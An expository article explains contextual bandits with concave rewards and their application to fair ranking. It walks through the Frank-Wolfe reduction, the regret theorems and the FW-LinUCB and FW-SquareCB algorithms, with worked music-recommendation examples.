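# Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards and Fair Ranking: The Work of Matteo Pirotta and Co-authors

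## The problem: several rewards, one concave objective and a different user each time

A contextual bandit with concave rewards (CBCR) is a machine learning problem in which a system makes a long series of choices, each for a different user or situation. Each choice brings several rewards at once, such as a click and some minutes of listening, and the system has to learn from experience how to best balance their long-run averages. Recommendation services face this problem whenever one measure of success is not enough. For example, a music service wants its listeners to enjoy what they hear, but musicians also have a stake in which tracks it plays.

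In *Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards, and an Application to Fair Ranking* (2022), Virginie Do, Elvis Dohmatob, Matteo Pirotta, Alessandro Lazaric and Nicolas Usunier gave a general method for this problem. All five worked at Meta AI, and Do was also at PSL University in Paris. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2023. Their main motive was fairness towards the people who supply a platform's items and depend on how often users see those items.

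### From one reward to several

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler in front of a row of them does not know which one pays best, and each pull gives information about that machine only. A contextual bandit adds some information before each choice. Suppose a music service picks one track for each listener who logs in. At round t it sees a context x_t, a list of numbers describing the listener, such as age, country and recent plays. It picks an action a_t, here one of K tracks, and observes how the listener responds. It never finds out how the same listener would have responded to another track. So it must sometimes pick tracks it knows little about, at the risk of a worse recommendation, because otherwise it may never discover the better ones.

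In the usual contextual bandit problem, the response is a single number. In CBCR it is a vector r_t of D numbers, whose expected value is μ(x_t)a_t. For a given listener x, μ(x) is a table with one row per reward and one column per track, and a is a list of K entries with a 1 for the chosen track and 0 everywhere else. Their product is the chosen track's column. If a holds probabilities instead, say 0.5 for each of two tracks, the product is the expected reward vector when a coin toss decides between them.

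### Why concave, and why the average comes first

The designer ranks these vectors with an objective f, a function that turns the D average rewards into one number to maximise. The designer chooses f in advance and gives it to the system, which has to learn only how listeners respond. The only requirement on the shape of f is that it be concave, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes above the graph. In practice this means diminishing returns.

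Suppose a music service has two acts to play, an established band and a newcomer. Let z₁ be the average listening the band gets per round and z₂ the newcomer's, and let f(z) = √z₁ + √z₂. Raising z₂ from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.32 to f, while raising z₁ from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 0.05. For simplicity, suppose also that every listener hears whatever is played to the end, so playing the band yields the reward vector (1, 0) and playing the newcomer yields (0, 1). If the service always plays the band, the average reward is (1, 0) and f is 1. If it alternates, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and f is about 1.41. The plain sum z₁ + z₂ would be 1 in both cases, giving no reason to prefer balance.

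Balance improves the objective only because the rewards are averaged before f is applied. If the service applied f to each round separately and then averaged the results, every round would score 1 whichever act it played, and alternating would score no better than playing the band forever. For any concave f, the value at the average is at least as large as the average of the values (Jensen's inequality), and the difference is the gain from variety over time. The worth of a single recommendation therefore depends on the running totals.

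Such objectives also arise outside music. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, give the example of an advertiser who wants equal numbers of clicks from men and women, or from each of several cities. The advertiser would accept a slightly uneven mixture but prefers one closer to even, and a concave function of the click counts expresses this more naturally than a hard quota. Do and colleagues use a sum of square roots, like the one above, as one of the fairness objectives in their ranking experiments.

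### The benchmark, the regret and the assumptions

To judge a learning system one needs to know how well it could have done. A policy π is a rule that maps each context to a probability distribution over actions. Do and colleagues define the optimum as the highest value that any policy can reach or approach:

f* = sup over π of f( E[ μ(x)π(x) ] )

It helps to read this from the inside out. Take a listener x and work out the expected reward vector under the policy, average that vector over all the listeners who might turn up, and only then apply f. The regret after T rounds is the shortfall from this optimum,

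R_T = f* − f(ŝ_T), where ŝ_T = (r₁ + … + r_T)/T

is the average of the reward vectors actually observed. In the example of the two acts f* is √2, or about 1.414. A service that has ended up with averages of 0.7 for the band and 0.3 for the newcomer scores 1.384, so its regret is 0.03. With a single reward and f(z) = z, the definition gives back the ordinary contextual bandit.

The regret is a difference between averages, so a good algorithm makes it shrink towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. This is called "vanishing regret". The best possible worst-case rate is about 1/√T, so cutting the regret tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

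The benchmark f* averages over all possible listeners, not just the T who actually came, but Do and colleagues prove that this makes little difference. Suppose someone knew μ and the full list of T listeners, and could choose the best distribution over actions for each of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value they reached would differ from f* by at most L·d·√(2 ln(4e²/δ)/T), where L bounds the steepness of f and d is the largest distance between two possible reward vectors. With L·d = 1, a million rounds and 95% confidence, this bound is less than 0.004. Scoring the algorithm by expected instead of observed rewards makes a difference of the same order. Both differences shrink like 1/√T, so neither choice would change the results in substance.

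The theorems assume that rewards stay within a bounded region and that the objective f is Lipschitz there. This means that moving the reward vector by some distance changes f by at most a constant L times that distance, so small errors in the averages cannot cause large errors in the score. The plain square root is not Lipschitz near zero, where its slope becomes infinite, so the theorems do not strictly cover it. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this, since √(z + 0.01) has a slope of 5 at zero. For their simplest result, Do and colleagues also require the slope of f to change smoothly, a condition they later drop.

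The most restrictive assumption is that the environment draws each user's context independently from one fixed distribution P and that the expected rewards μ(x) do not change over time. For a music service, this means that listeners' tastes do not drift and that today's recommendations do not influence who logs in tomorrow, which is plainly an idealisation. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Berthet and Perchet (2017), in *Fast Rates for Bandit Optimization with Upper-Confidence Frank-Wolfe*, point out that when an adversary picks the rewards, the average regret cannot fall to zero in some problems with global objectives. *α-Fair Contextual Bandits* studies an adversarial setting for one particular family of concave utilities.

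### What contexts do to the search for a policy

Without contexts, a policy is a single distribution over the K actions, and the expected reward vector depends linearly on its probabilities. If the designer knew the mean rewards, finding the best policy would be a standard concave maximisation over a simple set, which off-the-shelf software does well. Agrawal and Devanur show that, because f is concave, some fixed distribution over actions does at least as well in expectation as the best adaptive strategy.

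With contexts, a policy becomes a function that maps every possible listener to a distribution over tracks. If the features are continuous, there are infinitely many possible listeners. Making the features discrete does not help much. Twenty yes-or-no features already distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of listener, and with 50 tracks, the number of ways to assign one track to each kind has almost 1.8 million digits.

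An ordinary contextual bandit has just as many policies, but this causes no difficulty because the problem can be solved separately for each listener. With a single reward to add up, the best track for a listener is the one with the highest expected reward for that listener. With a concave f, the best track for one listener can depend on the tracks chosen for the others.

For example, suppose half the listeners are students and half are commuters. Students give the band 1 unit of listening when the service plays it, but the newcomer only 0.8. Commuters give 1 unit to either. If the service plays the band to every commuter, it should play the newcomer to students, because the averages are then (0.5, 0.4) and f is 1.34, whereas playing the band to students too gives averages of (1, 0) and an f of 1. If the service plays the newcomer to every commuter, it should play the band to students, because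 the averages are then (0.5, 0.5) and f is 1.41, against 0.95 if students also get the newcomer. The best recommendation for one listener therefore depends on what everybody else receives, and so on the whole distribution of listeners and rewards.

So even a designer who knew μ perfectly could not compute the optimum directly. In addition, μ and P are both unknown at the start, so the system must learn about listeners while it searches for a policy it has no practical way to write down.

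### What earlier methods could do

Before 2022, Agrawal and Devanur had solved the bandit problem with a concave objective but no contexts, and had also allowed constraints on the average reward vector. For every action and every reward, their algorithm keeps a range of values consistent with the data so far. In each round it chooses the distribution over actions that would score best if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. This is the upper confidence bound idea, in which uncertainty about an action makes the system more likely to try it. With m actions, the average regret after T rounds falls like √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors.

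Agrawal and Devanur also extended the method to a linear model in which known features describe each action. The bound then no longer grows with the number of actions, which is useful for a service with millions of adverts. In their main analysis, however, the features stay fixed over time and describe only the adverts, not the person who has just arrived. They remark that allowing the features to change would require only changes of notation, but the benchmark in their main text is still one distribution over actions for everybody, a much weaker standard than the best personalised policy.

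Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015), in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks*, came closest to the general problem. They do let a new context arrive at each round, and their regret has the same form as R_T. But the designer must supply a finite list Π of policies, and the algorithm aims to match the best random mixture of policies on that list. Mixtures matter for the same reason as with the two acts. In one of their examples with limited resources, two policies earn the same reward but each uses up a different resource, so switching evenly between them earns twice as much as sticking to either.

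Do and colleagues describe this approach as an explicit search through the policies, which seems a little unfair. Agrawal and colleagues access the list only through an oracle, a subroutine that returns the policy with the highest total reward on a given set of data, and the number of calls to it grows with the square root of ln|Π|. The real limit is the regret bound, which scales as √(K ln|Π|/T). For the 50 tracks and twenty yes-or-no features above, with every possible policy on the list, K ln|Π| is about 205 million, so (ignoring constants) the bound is uninformative until the service has made some 200 million recommendations. With continuous features, the full list is infinite and the bound is never informative. A designer can supply a shorter list, but then the guarantee holds only against mixtures of the policies on it.

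Agrawal and Devanur also gave a version of their algorithm that needs much less computation per round but has slightly larger regret. It uses Frank-Wolfe, an optimisation method that takes many small steps, each towards the point that looks best given the current slope of the objective. Two later works used the same method. Berthet and Perchet also combined it with upper confidence bounds, for K actions and no contexts. In their problem, the system minimises an unknown convex loss that depends on the proportions in which it has used the actions, whereas in CBCR the function is known and the rewards are not. They say that neither setting contains the other. They prove a rate of about √(K/T) for smooth functions in general and, more surprisingly, about 1/T for some narrower classes, both up to logarithmic factors.

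Cheung (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives*, applied Frank-Wolfe to a harder problem, in which actions also affect the situation the system faces next. Balancing rewards can then mean losing some reward, because moving from one good action to another may require passing through bad situations. In a companion paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Cheung shows that switching too often and switching too rarely both hurt, and that a policy that never changes can stay below the optimum forever. CBCR avoids this difficulty because the next listener arrives regardless of what the last one heard. But Cheung assumes finitely many states and actions and keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair. If each kind of listener in the running example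 were a state, the system would need 52 million estimates, and it could not use what it learned about one kind of listener for a nearly identical kind.

Do and colleagues claim the first CBCR algorithm proven to have vanishing regret without restricting the policy space. They achieve this by searching the set of average reward vectors that policies can produce, without ever representing a policy. That set has only D dimensions, however complicated the listeners are.

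Agrawal and colleagues limit the set of policies but let rewards depend on the context in any way. Do and colleagues place no restriction on policies, but a system needs some regularity in μ to learn it over a continuous range of listeners, for example expected rewards that are linear in known features. This is probably the better trade-off for a recommendation service, which already builds models to predict how users will respond and has no obvious way to draw up a good list of policies in advance.

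## How the problem reduces to a bandit with a single reward

Searching for the best average reward vector can replace searching for the best policy because f depends on a policy only through that vector. Do and colleagues define the feasible reward set

S = { E[ μ(x)π(x) ] : π any policy },

and f* is then simply the maximum of f over S.

Suppose a music service has two acts, A and B, and two equally common types of listener. A type 1 listener gives 1 unit of listening to A but only 0.2 to B, so the reward vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 0.2). A type 2 listener gives 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B, so the vectors are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6). Let the objective be f(z) = ln(0.1 + z₁) + ln(0.1 + z₂), where the 0.1 keeps the slopes finite. Playing A to everybody gives an average reward vector of (0.9, 0), and playing B to everybody gives (0, 0.4). Playing A to type 1 and B to type 2 gives (0.5, 0.3), and the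 reverse gives (0.4, 0.1). The averages from randomised policies fill in the parallelogram with these four corners, which is S.

S is convex however many types of listener there are. Choosing between two policies by a fair coin toss gives an average halfway between theirs, and a biased coin can give any other point on the line between them. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is normally easy because every local maximum is also a global maximum.

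The set S, which depends on both the listeners' tastes μ and their distribution P, is unknown, so the standard method, projected gradient ascent, cannot be used. That method takes a step uphill and, if the step leaves S, moves back to the nearest point inside, which requires knowing where the boundary of S lies.

### Frank-Wolfe, one listener at a time

Frank-Wolfe avoids projections. At each step it computes the gradient of f at the current point z_{t−1}, which is a list of D slopes, one per reward. It then finds the point s_t of S that has the largest dot product with this gradient, and moves a fraction of the way towards it:

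z_t = z_{t−1} + (s_t − z_{t−1})/t.

Finding s_t is much simpler than the original problem, though it still seems to require knowledge of S. With the gradient held fixed, a policy's score is a weighted sum of its average rewards, which equals the average of listeners' individual weighted sums. So the best track for one listener no longer depends on what the others hear. To reach s_t, the service would give each listener the track with their highest weighted reward.

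It does not have to do this for the whole population either. The next listener is a random draw from P, so the best choice for that one listener is, on average, as good as s_t. This is the first part of Lemma 1 in the paper by Do and colleagues:

E[ max over a of ⟨∇f(z_{t−1}), μ(x_t)a⟩ ] = max over s in S of ⟨∇f(z_{t−1}), s⟩.

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and the expectation is over the next listener x_t, given everything that has happened so far. In the example, the gradient at (0.9, 0) is (1, 10). Act B gives the best weighted reward for both types of listener, 2 for type 1 and 6 for type 2, and the average is 4. The best point of S for these weights is (0, 0.4), which also scores 4.

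When a new reward r_t arrives, the running average changes by (r_t − ŝ_{t−1})/t, which is the Frank-Wolfe step with the observed reward in place of s_t. The system therefore only has to keep the running average, compute the gradient at that average and choose a good track for the user who has just logged in.

Ordinary Frank-Wolfe always stays inside the set, but the running average can leave it. If the first listener is of type 1 and hears A, the average is (1, 0), although no policy can average more than 0.9 on the first reward. The proof below still holds because it works from any starting point. Do and colleagues also prove a more general version in which each step moves towards something other than the observed reward, such as the optimistic estimates that Agrawal and Devanur used. The bound then has an extra term for the distance between the resulting point and the true average.

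### What the changing weights achieve

The optimum is to play A to type 1 and B to type 2, which gives an average of (0.5, 0.3) and an f of about −1.43. Weighting both rewards equally, regardless of the running average, would mean playing A to both types of listener, which gives (0.9, 0) and an f of about −2.30. The table shows the choices that the gradient weights produce at three different averages.

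| Average so far | Weights | Type 1: A or B | Type 2: A or B | Average these choices would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | (1, 10) | 1 or 2: play B | 0.8 or 6: play B | (0, 0.4) |
| (0, 0.4) | (10, 2) | 10 or 0.4: play A | 8 or 1.2: play A | (0.9, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.3) | (1.67, 2.5) | 1.67 or 0.5: play A | 1.33 or 1.5: play B | (0.5, 0.3) |

When B has had no listening, its weight is so high that even type 1 listeners hear it, and the opposite happens when A has had none. At (0.5, 0.3), the recommended choices reproduce the same average, so no further gain is possible.

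The steps shrink, so the system does not keep swinging back and forth as the first two rows might suggest. Suppose the service knows μ and moves by the average over both types instead of one listener at a time. If it starts at (0.9, 0), its next step takes it to (0.45, 0.2), where the weights are (1.82, 3.33). These weights, and those at every later step, favour A for type 1 and B for type 2. After 10 steps f is 0.068 below the optimum, and after 100 it is 0.007 below.

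Fixed weights would also lead to the right choices here if they counted B's listening between 1.33 and 5 times as much as A's, but the designer would have to know μ to find that range. In other problems, no such range exists. If every listener gives one full unit to whichever act the service plays, the service will always play the act with the larger fixed weight, and equal weights only produce a tie. Weights that follow the running average make the service switch between the acts, so it reaches an even mixture.

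### The bandit problem that remains

In practice the service does not know μ, so it cannot compute the weighted rewards and has to learn them. That is an ordinary bandit problem with one reward. The reward in round t is the dot product of the current gradient with the observed vector,

r̃_t = ⟨∇f(ŝ_{t−1}), r_t⟩,

and the context is the listener's features together with the gradient. Do and colleagues measure success at this task by the scalar regret, which I will write R_scal here as the sum over all T rounds of

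max over a of ⟨∇f(ŝ_{t−1}), μ(x_t)a⟩ − ⟨∇f(ŝ_{t−1}), r_t⟩.

Unlike R_T, this is a running total and not an average, so a good algorithm lets it grow more slowly than T.

The bandit algorithm must cope with contexts that an adversary might have chosen. Listeners arrive at random, but the gradient depends on everything the system has played so far, so the combined contexts do not come from a fixed distribution. An algorithm that assumes they do would have no guarantee here. The rewards are easier to handle because the expected reward for a given context and action never changes.

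Researchers have studied this combination of adversarial contexts and random rewards extensively, especially in the linear case, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. If each of the D rewards is linear in the features, their weighted sum is also linear once the features are expanded to include their products with the gradient. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026), which reduces a different problem to the same linear class, lists three suitable algorithms whose regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The reduction works with any algorithm that has a bound on R_scal, including algorithms for nonlinear rewards.

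### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 2 converts the scalar regret into a bound on the regret of the original problem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ [ R_scal + L·D_K·√(2T ln(1/δ)) + C̃ ln(eT) ] / T.

Here L bounds the steepness of f, and D_K is the largest distance between two points of K, a bounded convex set that contains every possible reward vector. Moving a given distance changes the gradient of f by at most C times that distance. C̃ is C·D_K²/2, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The bandit algorithm's bound on R_scal usually holds with probability 1 − δ′, in which case the combined bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

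With L = D_K = C = 1, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the square-root term contributes about 0.0245 and the logarithmic term about 0.0005. The constants can be much larger. In the example with two types of listener and no noise in the rewards, L is about 10.5, D_K about 1.17 and C is 100, because the logarithm curves sharply near zero. The two terms then contribute about 0.30 and 0.07 after 10,000 rounds, compared with a difference of 0.88 between the optimum and always playing A. After a million rounds, they contribute 0.03 and 0.001.

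The proof follows the progress of f from one round to the next. Write g_t for the gradient ∇f(ŝ_{t−1}). Since the gradient changes at a limited rate, f cannot fall far below its tangent over a short distance, and round t moves the average by at most D_K/t. This gives the ascent inequality

f(ŝ_t) ≥ f(ŝ_{t−1}) + ⟨g_t, r_t − ŝ_{t−1}⟩/t − C̃/t².

If the observed reward were the ideal point s_t, the dot product would be at least f* − f(ŝ_{t−1}), which is the current regret R_{t−1}, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. The actual reward can score lower than s_t for two reasons. The listener who turned up may have had less to offer than the average listener, and the system may have picked the wrong track or met with bad luck in the response. Call the loss from the arrival ε_t and the loss from the choice and response η_t:

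ε_t = ⟨g_t, s_t⟩ − max over a of ⟨g_t, μ(x_t)a⟩

η_t = max over a of ⟨g_t, μ(x_t)a⟩ − ⟨g_t, r_t⟩.

Putting these into the ascent inequality and multiplying by t gives

t·R_t ≤ (t − 1)·R_{t−1} + ε_t + η_t + C̃/t.

When we add these inequalities for t = 1 to T, the sum telescopes: each t·R_t on the left cancels the same quantity on the right of the next inequality, so only T·R_T remains. The η_t add up to R_scal by definition, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T, which equals ln(eT).

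That leaves the sum of the ε_t. By Lemma 1, each ε_t has an expected value of zero given the past, and its absolute value is at most L·D_K. Azuma's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum is at most L·D_K·√(2T ln(1/δ)). Dividing by T gives the theorem.

### Why the rate is close to the best possible

An algorithm whose scalar regret grows like √T gives an average regret of order 1/√T. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, because CBCR includes the ordinary contextual bandit, where the worst-case total regret is at least of order √T. This lower bound arises because a system needs about 1/h² observations to tell apart two tracks whose average rewards differ by a small amount h. If h is about 1/√T, the system may spend much of the T rounds on the worse track, losing about 1/√T each time.

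Many problems are easier than this because one track is clearly better for each listener. Ordinary bandit algorithms can then have a total regret that grows only logarithmically. Do and colleagues leave open whether CBCR algorithms can benefit similarly. Their proof as it stands cannot show this, because the bound on the ε_t is of order √T even for a system that knows μ and makes no mistakes.

### When listeners do not arrive at random

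Most of the argument works for any sequence of listeners. The ascent inequality and the telescoping sum hold for any rewards, and the bandit algorithm can handle adversarial contexts. Only Lemma 1 and the use of Azuma's inequality require listeners to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee fails without that assumption.

Suppose that in the example all the type 1 listeners arrive in the first half and all the type 2 listeners in the second. Even if the service knows μ, it sees only type 1 listeners at first and balances the two acts among them. Its average settles near (0.7, 0.06), where the weights are (1.25, 6.25). The best point of S scores 2.5 with these weights, but a type 1 listener can yield only 1.25, so ε_t is about 1.25 in each round when it should average zero. In the second half the service mostly plays B to make up for this, and it finishes near (0.41,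 0.28) with an f of about −1.63. That is 0.20 below the optimum, however large T is. The service should have played A to every type 1 listener, but it could not tell from its data that listeners more willing to hear B would arrive later.

A daily cycle would probably do much less harm over a long run. After a year, one more day hardly changes the running average, so the weights stay almost constant while all the usual types of listener appear, and the ε_t nearly cancel. Slow changes, such as a service's expansion into a new country, are more dangerous.

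In *α-Fair Contextual Bandits*, Siddhant Chaudhary and Abhishek Sinha drop the assumption and let an adversary choose both the contexts and the rewards, though it must fix them in advance. There are M possible contexts and N actions. The objective is the sum over actions of R_i^(1−α)/(1−α), where R_i is the total reward from action i and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the objective is the total reward, and higher values of α favour a more equal division among the actions. Their algorithm also weights each reward by the current slope of the objective, here R_i^(−α). It runs a separate bandit for each context, and all the bandits share the same running totals.

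The guarantee is weaker because it allows a constant-factor gap between the algorithm's utility and the best fixed policy's. The best fixed policy's utility is at most c_α = (1−α)^(−(1−α)) times the algorithm's, plus a term of order MN²T^((1−α)/2) up to logarithmic factors. The utility grows like T^(1−α), so the extra term eventually becomes negligible, but the factor c_α remains. This factor is 1.41 at α = 0.5 and always below 1.445, so in the long run the algorithm is guaranteed at least 69% of the best fixed policy's utility. Chaudhary and Sinha cite a 2023 result that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without such a factor, even if it sees the rewards of all the actions after every round.

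Two papers fall between these extremes. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) obtains vanishing regret for α-fair objectives by restricting what the adversary can do. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, allow any sequence of contexts but, like Do and colleagues, keep the rewards random. In their problem each action has a reward and a cost, and they too reduce it to a single-reward bandit whose weights change over time. With linear rewards and costs, both the regret and the total violation of the cost limit grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, under some conditions on the benchmark. But their objective is a plain sum of rewards, and in their main setting the benchmark policy must respect the cost limit in every round, so it never makes the trade-offs between listeners that a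 concave objective requires.

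## Algorithms built from the reduction, and a test on several metrics

Do and colleagues illustrate the reduction with two algorithms, FW-LinUCB and FW-SquareCB, for a system that picks one item from a list of K. FW stands for Frank-Wolfe, and the rest of each name is the underlying bandit algorithm.

### FW-LinUCB: linear rewards and a confidence bonus

LinUCB is a standard algorithm for rewards that are linear in known features. Suppose d numbers describe each pairing of a listener and a track, and each of the D rewards is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise. The unknown weights then form a table with D rows and d columns.

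In each round, FW-LinUCB computes the gradient at the running average. It makes D copies of each track's features, multiplies each copy by the corresponding component of the gradient, and stacks the results. For example, with a gradient of (2, 0.5), a track with features (1, 0.5, 2) gets the six features (2, 1, 4, 0.5, 0.25, 1). The track's expected weighted reward is a weighted sum of these dD numbers, with the entries of the unknown table as coefficients. Because the gradient enters only through the features, the coefficients stay the same when the gradient changes, so old observations remain useful.

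The system estimates the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. To each track's predicted reward it adds the bonus

α_t·√(x̃ᵀV⁻¹x̃),

where x̃ is the stacked feature vector and V is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of x̃x̃ᵀ over the tracks played so far. The bonus is large for tracks unlike those the system has already played. The factor α_t is just large enough that, with high probability, prediction plus bonus never falls below the true expected reward. The system plays the track with the highest total, then updates the regression and the running average.

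Up to constants, the regret R_T is at most

L·D_K·dD·ln((1 + T·L·D_K/(dD))/δ)/√T.

The bound does not include the number of tracks, but it has the number of rewards as a factor. If L·D_K = 1, the regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. With 10 features and δ = 0.05, that takes about 350,000 rounds for 5 rewards and about 7 million for 20.

Part of this overhead looks avoidable, because the system observes all D rewards but the regression uses only their weighted sum. Separate regressions for the D rewards could share one d × d matrix instead of needing a dD × dD one, and the formula Do and colleagues give for their experiments appears to work this way.

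### FW-SquareCB: any regression method

Foster and Rakhlin (2020) introduced SquareCB in *Beyond UCB* for rewards that need not be linear. It uses an online regression oracle for learning, a program that predicts each outcome before it is observed. The oracle's total squared error must stay close to that of the best function in a chosen class, such as linear functions or decision trees.

In FW-SquareCB, the oracle predicts the whole reward vector for each track, and the system takes the dot product with the gradient. The track with the highest result leads. Every other track gets the probability

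1/(K + γ_t × its predicted shortfall from the leader),

and the leader gets the rest. Suppose there are three tracks and the gradient is (2, 1).

| Track | Predicted rewards | Weighted reward | Probability if γ_t = 20 | Probability if γ_t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| B | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The system tries B more often than C because a smaller error in the predictions would make B the best choice. γ_t grows roughly like √t, so the last column corresponds to about a hundred times as many rounds as the one before it. If the running average shifts and the gradient becomes (1, 3), the weighted rewards become 0.9, 1.1 and 0.4. B then has the highest weighted reward, although the oracle's predictions haven't changed.

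Let R_oracle(T) be a bound on the oracle's excess squared error over T rounds. The regret of FW-SquareCB is then of order

L·√(K·(R_oracle(T) + D_K²·ln(T/δ))/T).

For linear rewards, R_oracle(T) is of order dD·ln T, so the regret grows only with the square root of the number of rewards, but it also grows with the square root of the number of tracks. Ignoring constants, this bound is lower than FW-LinUCB's when there are fewer than about dD·ln T tracks, which is about 2,800 with 10 features, 20 rewards and a million rounds. A service that chooses among millions of tracks would do better with FW-LinUCB if its rewards are linear.

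The earlier Frank-Wolfe methods all relied on upper confidence bounds, which are easy to compute for linear rewards but not for richer models. Foster and Rakhlin point out that, for general function classes, confidence-based methods need strong assumptions about the class or the data, and their regret can grow linearly in T when those assumptions fail. The reduction works however the bandit algorithm explores, so SquareCB and later algorithms can be used for CBCR.

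The guarantee still requires that the class of functions contain the true μ and that the oracle's error bound hold for any sequence of listeners and tracks. Sarkar and Sinha note that efficient online regression methods exist for only a limited set of function classes. A service can therefore run the algorithm with a neural network, but the guarantee may not hold.

### Objectives with kinks

Theorem 2 requires the slope of f to change smoothly, which rules out some natural objectives. One is the generalised Gini function,

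f(z) = w₁z₍₁₎ + w₂z₍₂₎ + … + w_D z₍D₎,

where z₍₁₎ is the smallest of the D average rewards, z₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on, and the weights never increase along the list. The worst-served metric therefore counts most, whichever it happens to be. With weights 1 and 1/2, the averages (0.9, 0.3) score 0.75 and (0.6, 0.6) score 0.9.

Economists introduced the function to measure income inequality. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, applied it to bandits without contexts, using a version for costs that gives the largest component the most weight. They highlight its fairness property, which is that moving an amount from a better-off component to a worse-off one never worsens the score, as long as the two do not swap ranks. Their algorithm adjusts a distribution over actions by gradient descent, and its regret falls like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors.

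The function has a kink wherever two metrics tie. In the example, the gradient jumps from (0.5, 1) when the first average is larger to (1, 0.5) when it is smaller. The best solution is often a tie, so the running average tends to move toward the kink.

Do and colleagues replace f in round t by a smooth approximation, known as its Moreau-Yosida regularisation:

f_t(z) = max over y of [ f(y) − (√(t+1)/(2β₀))·‖y − z‖² ].

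The approximation gives z the value of a better point y nearby, minus a penalty that grows with the squared distance between them. The designer sets the constant β₀, and β stands for β₀/√(t+1). The weights in the example now change linearly from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) as z₁ − z₂ goes from −β/2 to β/2, and both are 0.75 at a tie. With β₀ = 1, this transition extends 0.05 to either side of the tie after about 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000.

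If prox(z) is the y that attains the maximum, the gradient of the approximation is (prox(z) − z)/β. Equation 66 in the appendix by Do and colleagues has the sign reversed, which would make the system decrease the objective. For f(z) = z with a single reward, prox(z) is z + β, so the formula (prox(z) − z)/β correctly gives a gradient of 1.

Theorem 3 gives the guarantee for objectives with kinks. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

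R_T ≤ R_scal,sm/T + (L·D_K/√T)·( D_K/(L·β₀) + 3L·β₀/D_K + √(2 ln(1/δ)) ),

where R_scal,sm is the scalar regret computed with the gradients of the approximations. Setting β₀ = D_K/L makes the first two terms in the bracket add up to 4, and no choice of β₀ gets them below about 3.46. With L·D_K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the part of the bound that does not come from the bandit algorithm is 0.064 after 10,000 rounds.

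The smoothing can tighten over time because the steps shrink faster than the curvature grows. The curvature in round t is about √t/β₀, and the system moves the average by at most D_K/t. Each round therefore adds about D_K²/(2β₀√t) to the telescoping sum in the proof of Theorem 2. These terms total at most D_K²√T/β₀, so their average over T rounds falls like 1/√T. The gap between f_t and f is at most L²β/2, which falls at the same rate.

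Agrawal and Devanur had used a similar approximation with a fixed smoothing level, which they needed to know T in advance to choose. Their bound is of order √(ln T/T). Tightening the approximation over time removes both the need to know T and the logarithm in the bound. Do and colleagues acknowledge that removing the logarithm may not matter much in practice, because the bandit algorithm's own regret often contains one.

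### The test on several metrics

Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas (2020), in *Bandit based optimization of multiple objectives on a music streaming platform*, had already applied the generalised Gini function to contextual recommendation at Spotify. Their algorithm, MOLinCB, extends the gradient method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues to contexts but has no regret guarantee. The Spotify data are not public, so Do and colleagues compared their algorithms with MOLinCB only on the synthetic environments from Mehrotra and colleagues' paper.

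These environments have 50 items to choose from (200 in some further runs) and either 5 or 20 metrics. Ten random features describe each item in each round, and the expected value of each metric is linear in them, with hidden coefficients between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of the expected reward. The Gini weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the worst-served metric carries about half the total weight. Do and colleagues repeated every simulation with 100 random seeds.

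FW-SquareCB did about as well as MOLinCB, and both levelled off after roughly 100 rounds. A third version, which picks a random item in a small share of rounds, also matched the baseline. Every version did best with very little exploration. For FW-SquareCB, the better setting was γ_t = 10,000·√t. With this setting, after 100 rounds, an item whose predicted weighted reward is 0.01 below the leader's has about a 0.1% chance of being selected.

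This is an easy test. The features change at random in every round, so even a system that always plays the apparent best item sees varied data, which is probably why exploration hardly helps. All the hidden coefficients are positive, so an item that does well on one metric tends to do well on the others, and the metrics conflict only mildly. The theorems do not strictly cover these environments, because normally distributed rewards have no upper limit. Compared with MOLinCB, Do and colleagues can claim a convergence guarantee under their stated assumptions, but not a higher score.

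### Hard constraints

Some requirements are strict limits, such as a minimum amount of listening for every act. Do and colleagues left such constraints to future work. A designer can approximate one within CBCR by subtracting a penalty from f, for example c times the amount by which the newcomer's average falls short of 0.2. The objective remains concave, and smoothing removes the kink at 0.2. However, the guarantee then covers only the combined score, and a larger c weakens the bound by making the objective steeper.

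Sarkar and Sinha, whose objective is a plain sum of rewards, use an oracle to predict each action's reward and cost separately. Their algorithm subtracts the predicted cost, multiplied by a weight, from the predicted reward, then applies a probability rule like SquareCB's. The weight is the slope of a convex function at the total cost so far, so it rises as costs build up.

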